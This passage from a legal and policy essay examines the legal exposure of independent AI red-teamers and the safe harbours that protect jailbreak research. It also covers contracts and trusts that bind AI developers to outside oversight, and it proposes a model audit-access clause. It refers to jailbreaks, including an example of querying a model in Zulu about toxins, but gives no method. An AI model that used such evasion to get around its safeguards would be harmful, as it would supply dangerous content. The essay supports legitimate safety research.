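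A lawsuit or prosecution is less likely but would be far more serious. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows criminal charges and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to reach that information, whatever his motive. The majority noted that the government's reading of the law would criminalise millions of people who break a website's terms or use a work computer for private errands.

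After *Van Buren*, a researcher has a good argument that sending prompts from her own account is not hacking, even if the terms forbid them. Her argument is weaker if a prompt gets her into another customer's data or an internal system, which her account never entitled her to reach. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put parts of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too.

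A ban makes the researcher's legal position worse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it kept collecting data after receiving a letter telling it to stop. If a developer tells the researcher to stay away and she opens a second account to finish her tests, the developer could similarly argue that her access was unauthorised.

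The developer might also sue the researcher for breach of contract, though it would have to prove a loss to recover substantial damages. X brought such a claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from X for critical reports. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. California has a law for quickly ending lawsuits meant to punish speech, but a researcher would still need a lawyer to invoke it.

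Researchers may also face liability under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It is unsettled whether a jailbreak counts as bypassing such a measure. If it does, a court could award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, or up to $1.25 million for 500 prompts if each counted as a separate act.

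Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. Researchers asked for one to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register found that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. She accepted that the research was important but thought Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. The refusal left researchers without the certainty they wanted, though it did not make AI testing illegal. An existing exemption for security research offers little help, because anyone testing a computer system they do not own needs its owner's permission.

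Researchers' main protection from prosecution is a 2022 Justice Department policy against bringing federal computer-access charges over good-faith security research. But the department can change the policy, and the policy does not restrict private lawsuits. It also defines such research as work on security flaws, so a test for racial bias might not qualify. Researchers have to rely mainly on the developer's own promises for protection from the developer.

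### The 2024 proposal and the safe harbours that followed

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and seven colleagues proposed, in an article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI developers make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would not sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop developers from closing or restricting those researchers' accounts. Both would cover testing for any undesirable output that a company's terms prohibited, not just traditional security problems such as stolen passwords.

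Longpre and colleagues found that several companies already protected traditional security research but not research into how models behave. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Longpre and his co-authors assessed seven developers in the paper behind the proposal and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

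Longpre and a larger group, including software-security experts and lawyers, returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), arguing that AI lagged far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. They recommended standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with broad legal protection, and a shared system for sending a report to every company it might concern. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak often works on several developers' models, and one company's permission to a researcher does not cover the others' models.

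HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, now offers its clients a standard promise to AI testers, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it gives good-faith testing a limited exemption from conflicting parts of its terms of service. The company also agrees not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the tester, the company will say on request that the tester acted in good faith. The statement covers tests for unintended outputs as well as security flaws, so it could protect a researcher who tests a model by asking it in Zulu about toxins.

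Adoption is optional, and Anthropic's own safe harbour remains narrower. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope. The rules it published in May 2026 for its main bug bounty, which pays people for finding security flaws, also exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but that invitation does not commit the company to overlooking how they found them.

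### Would a safe harbour hold up?

A researcher would normally use a safe harbour as a defence, which makes it easier to rely on than a promise of access. If a developer sued her for hacking, she could cite its published permission as evidence that her access was authorised, without having to prove a contract. Promissory estoppel could also serve as a defence, even in England. In Hohfeld's terms, the developer gave her a privilege to run the tests. It can withdraw that privilege for future tests, but it should not be able to make tests she ran with permission unlawful after the fact.

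The researcher might also have a contract with the developer. Under American law, a public promise can count as an offer that people accept by doing what was requested, and whoever made the offer generally can't withdraw it once someone has begun. However, a developer can reserve the power to withdraw before the work is finished. Anthropic says it may change its disclosure policy at any time, but that flaws disclosed before a change remain covered by the old version.

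This leaves a gap for unfinished research. If a researcher starts testing on 1 March, the developer narrows its policy on 10 March, and she reports on 20 March, Anthropic's clause does not protect her, because she had disclosed nothing before the change. HackerOne's wording has a similar gap because it covers research reported "while this program is active". HackerOne takes the view in *Safe Harbor*, its guide for clients and researchers, that protection may not be removed retroactively. A judge might use that guidance to interpret an unclear promise, but would start with the promise itself. The researcher could still argue that her tests before 10 March were authorised when she ran them.

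Companies change these programmes. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty. It continued to process the reports it already had, and the safe harbour in the new rules was almost identical to the old one.

The developer's power to judge good faith is a more serious weakness. Anthropic's safe harbour protects researchers only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that they acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against letting one party decide this alone. It recommends that the two parties try to agree and, if they can't, rely on accepted research practice. California's duty of good faith might stop Anthropic from inventing a reason to deny protection, but a researcher deciding whether to run a test could not be sure of that.

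A developer that promises not to sue a researcher can still close her account. Anthropic's safe harbour covers only legal action, and HackerOne's AI statement does not mention account bans. A researcher could argue that, since the HackerOne statement exempts her tests from the terms of service, the company cannot ban her for breaking those terms. That argument fails if the company can end the account for any reason, as Anthropic can with consumer subscriptions. The developer's promise also does not bind anyone else, so prosecutors, or a customer whose data appeared during the test, could still act against her.

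### Programmes for approved researchers

Developers prefer to give permission to people they have checked. Participants accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* get free access to a model to look for universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests). Anthropic also runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose members can apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. The people Anthropic accepts into these programmes get the permission they need, but nobody has a right to be accepted.

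Other programmes offer access without permission to test. Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists for one year in *Expanding support for scientists*. A biologist could use such an account to analyse data, but the announcement does not suspend the ban on jailbreaking.

In 2026, Anthropic piloted a different kind of access, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software then grouped the answers, and the researchers received descriptions of the groups and their sizes but never saw the conversations.

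The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

The partners' contracts let them publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect users' privacy and confidential information, remove information that would help people break its rules, and check accuracy. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly groups that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading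 results.

The researchers' independence was limited in practice because Anthropic chose partners it already knew, ran every query on its own servers and had the final say on what data to share. Nobody could read the underlying conversations, so errors in Claude's answers were hard to catch. The partners first tried their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. The pilot also excluded business and API customers, so it could not show how companies use Claude.

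Privacy is a good reason for some of these limits. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they could not. But Anthropic could protect privacy equally well if an independent body chose the researchers. It has invited others to express interest and is still deciding whether to expand the programme. Until it does, an outsider has no right of access to enforce, unlike a researcher with a statutory claim to platform data under the Digital Services Act.

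### Misuse presented as research

Developers' main argument for keeping their discretion to ban accounts is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Someone seeking instructions for making a toxin may send the same prompts as a researcher testing whether the chatbot will provide them. If the developer had to leave an account open until it could prove bad faith, the attacker might get the instructions first. Explaining each ban in detail could also teach attackers how to avoid the next one.

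Longpre and colleagues accept that telling honest researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. They suggest that independent third parties help to review researchers in advance, or at least review disputed suspensions afterwards. Researchers would have to follow disclosure rules and be able to justify their actions later. They point out that bans deter honest researchers more than attackers, who have less reason to obey the terms and may open another account.

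Registering testers would make it easier for a developer to recognise their traffic. Anthropic's bug bounty already requires participants to use a special email address and attach their username to each request for this purpose. A developer could extend this to model testing and agree not to ban registered testers unless an outside reviewer found evidence of misuse. If the prompts were about weapons, the developer could pause the account during the review and let the tester continue with harmless substitutes.

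Reviewing researchers in advance can shut out students and hobbyists who have no institution to vouch for them, including some of the most useful testers. If the developer does the reviewing, it can also turn away its critics. Reviewing bans afterwards leaves testing open to anyone, but a reviewer who takes two months to restore an account will be too late for many projects. A developer could reduce that harm by promising a decision within a week and preserving the tester's data in the meantime, and it could still act immediately in an emergency.

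## Contracts and trusts by which a developer can bind itself to outsiders

A developer can give outsiders firmer rights without new legislation by signing a contract that they may enforce, or by transferring money or voting power to an independent trustee. Researchers and companies have designed several such arrangements, each with a different gap.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that AI developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, reduce any harm from the AI that produced the profits. No developer appears to have signed such a clause.

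The amount depends on the developer's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The proposal's illustrative rates are:

| Annual profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in this band that the developer donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
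| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world product reaches $268 trillion and a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profit.

Directors cannot give away shareholders' money for no reason, so O'Keefe and colleagues had to show that directors could lawfully sign the promise. Delaware law lets corporations donate to charity, and courts usually defer to directors who expect the company to benefit. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a company's charitable gift because it was reasonable, using the limit on tax-deductible corporate giving as a guide. That limit is now 10% of taxable income. The donation in the example would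 fall just within it, but a developer earning 10% of world product would owe about 18%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise as of when it is signed, when a windfall is unlikely and the expected cost is low. The company may gain goodwill from governments and employees immediately.

A developer's promise to donate may be harder to enforce than to make lawfully. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* questions whether the usual contract remedies would work. If the developer made its promise to an industry body, that body could claim little in damages, because it would lose nothing if the donation failed to reach a charity.

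An English case shows a way around this problem. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised that after the merchant died he would pay the widow £5 a week. The nephew stopped after one payment. The merchant's estate had lost almost nothing, but the House of Lords held that the widow, as administrator of the estate, could get an order making the nephew pay. A developer could avoid the problem altogether by making the promise in a windfall clause directly to the foundation that would receive the money. The foundation could then sue for the debt.

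Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more serious objection. Lawyers will have a small budget for drafting the clause because they must write it before anyone knows whether a windfall will occur, but a developer that later wants to escape can spend some of the windfall on finding loopholes. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* gives the example of a $10 million drafting budget protecting $10 trillion. Big internet companies already use loopholes to pay very little tax. One possible loophole is for a developer to move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. The clause can bind subsidiaries too, but its drafters cannot anticipate every new corporate structure.

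Anthropic has tried something simpler that does not depend on a future windfall. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Anthropic can use the fund for donations or to support its mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. An outside charity therefore appears to have no claim to any particular sum.

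### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors without going to court. This right comes from its single Class T share, which has no financial value. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. If the board ignored a serious danger, the trustees could replace some of its members. In Hohfeld's terms, the trust has a power over the board's membership but no claim to any particular safety measure.

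The trust controls fewer board seats than its formal majority suggests. It fills three on its own and nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide the other three seats. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that this share was missing from the first draft of Anthropic's listing documents. Adding it later created a second centre of control but left the trust's right to elect directors in place.

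*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The Wall Street Journal article also describes a power to block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 introduction to the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, mentions only a right to notice.

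In that announcement, Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but it included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company argued that people rarely get such a structure right the first time. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful.

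The size of that supermajority is harder to establish. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), one route before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, excluding some classes of shares, and another required majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The rules changed again with the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust, but only if the employees join them. If he is right, the people whose work the trust oversees can overrule it by acting together. Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters.

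An outsider cannot sue to make the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do their job. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. According to a passage by its lawyers in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Both may have financial reasons to prefer a less demanding trust.

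This matters even when nobody acts in bad faith. A director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) urged the trust to fill it. The public could complain about the delay but had no way to end it. The trustees also choose their own successors, so weak trustees could appoint weak successors.

### Meta's Oversight Board

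Users of Facebook and Instagram can ask Meta's Oversight Board to review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has 60 days to respond to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them. It implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

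For example, in 2023 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta must take down a video in which Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Sen threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust it cannot revoke. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can spend the money only on the Board, according to the Board's announcement of the second contribution. Meta therefore cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back what it has paid, but it can decline to pay more. Reuters reported that Meta added $13 million in May 2026 to keep the Board running through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations, Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board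 With Additional Funding*.

The trust secures the funding but does not give users an enforceable right to have Meta obey a ruling. If Meta ignored a ruling in a user's favor, the user would have to show that the charter was part of their contract with Meta or was meant to let users sue. Meta's strongest reason to comply is probably its reputation, since ignoring a public ruling would undermine a body it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

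A larger gap is that Meta can change its content policies without the Board's approval, because the Board's decisions bind it only on particular posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. In April the Board ordered Meta to remove three posts from the time of Britain's 2024 riots, but on the policy changes it could only criticise Meta for announcing them hastily and call on it to assess their effects on human rights. A panel that checked whether an AI developer had followed its safety framework would have the same weakness if the developer could rewrite the framework alone.

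### The OpenAI and Microsoft expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A lot of money depends on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights would last only until then.

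Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API on its Azure cloud until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030 ended, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* stresses that OpenAI could no longer make the declaration alone.

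Only the two companies could rely on the clause. The public had an interest in knowing whether OpenAI had built such a system, but a safety group would probably not have counted as a third-party beneficiary, because this was a commercial agreement about intellectual property and cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI soon dropped the clause. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, they said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) said simplified the partnership. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported the end of the arrangement. The companies needed nobody else's consent to end it, whereas OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California's Attorney General without the Attorney General's approval.

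### Choices for the drafter

A contract meant to protect outsiders should name someone who can enforce it and has a reason to. Anthropic's trust leaves enforcement to the company and its stockholders. An evaluator is a better choice, but it may stay quiet so that it gets invited back. An independent foundation with its own legal budget, and no wish to test models itself, would have less to lose by suing.

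The foundation would also need protection against amendment, or the developer could do what OpenAI and Microsoft did. Banning all changes would be unwise, because testing methods go out of date. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* offers legal tools for decisions that have to last through such changes. A simple approach is to let the developer and the evaluator update technical details, but require the foundation's consent for any change that shortens or narrows the access.

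Meta's trust is a good model for funding, provided that the developer pays several years in advance. The same trust could hold a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks its promise. The contract should set how much of the deposit the developer loses for each day the evaluator is without access, because a non-profit evaluator would struggle to prove its own loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum if they consider it a penalty. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver objected to an £85 charge for overstaying the two-hour limit in a free car park by nearly an hour. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge, although the parking company had suffered no direct loss, because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the sum was not out of proportion to it. A foundation could argue that it has a similar interest in having experts test models before release.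 California courts generally enforce a fixed sum unless it was unreasonable when the parties signed the contract.

Finally, someone other than the developer must resolve disputes quickly. The AGI panel was a sensible idea in this respect, since experts may understand a technical question better than a judge. If access lasts only weeks, an arbitrator would also need the power to make urgent orders.

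### A model audit-access clause

A short clause using these devices might read:

1. Before it releases a new model or puts it into general use inside the company, the Developer will give an evaluator chosen by the Foundation 30 consecutive days of access to the version it intends to use. The evaluator will have the same access as the Developer's own risk-assessment staff.
2. The Developer will not release the model or put it into general use until the 30 days are complete. It will replace any day of access that the evaluator loses.
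3. The Developer may suspend access for up to 48 hours to stop a specific security threat, and must immediately send the Foundation its reasons in writing.
4. The Developer has irrevocably paid $200 million to an independent trustee. For each day on which it wrongly denies access, the trustee will pay $5 million to a fund for AI safety testing that neither the Developer nor the evaluator controls.
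5. The Foundation and the evaluator may each enforce this clause. An emergency arbitrator will decide any request to restore access within 72 hours, and the trustee will pay the reasonable costs of bringing it.
6. This clause binds the Developer's affiliates and successors. Changing it requires the Foundation's written consent, and no change applies to a model already in training.

If the developer closed the evaluator's account on day 10, the foundation could apply to the arbitrator that afternoon. The 72-hour limit matters because ordinary emergency procedures can be too slow. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, for example, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to make an order after receiving the file. The second term matters even more, because it prevents the developer from using the dispute to shorten the evaluation. The developer would still have to give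 the evaluator the remaining 20 days before releasing the model.

### How the clause could fail

A rich developer might treat the payment as a cost of business. According to Legal 500, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so the $5 million daily payment would be about 4% of its revenue. A much larger sum would deter more breaches but would be easier to challenge as a penalty. The ban on early release is therefore the stronger protection, if a court will enforce it. A judge might hesitate to keep a useful product off the market because of a contract with a private foundation.

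Leike's objection applies here too. A developer could call a powerful new system an update to an old model, or let hundreds of employees use it and deny that this was "general use". Definitions based on computing power or test results would help, but developers may find ways to build more dangerous models that those definitions don't cover. The contract could let the arbitrator extend the clause to models that plainly fall within its purpose, though this would make the developer's obligations less predictable and its board less willing to approve the contract.

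Some events could make the clause unenforceable, however well it is drafted. The foundation could not hold a developer to it if an export order, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, made the evaluator's access illegal. A developer in bankruptcy in the United States could ask the court to let it abandon the contract. Money already in the trust would be better protected, but it would not restore the evaluator's access.

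The foundation could also become too close to the developer or stop paying attention, and either problem would be harder to correct if its board appointed its own members. An evaluator with its own right to sue could act if the foundation did not. A public official could be a third enforcer, but political pressure might then influence which cases the official brings.

The hardest part may be getting a developer to sign. The Windfall Clause is easy to promise because the windfall may never come, but an access clause could delay the next product. A developer worried about falling behind could make the clause take effect only after two named rivals had signed the same text, though each company could then wait for the others.
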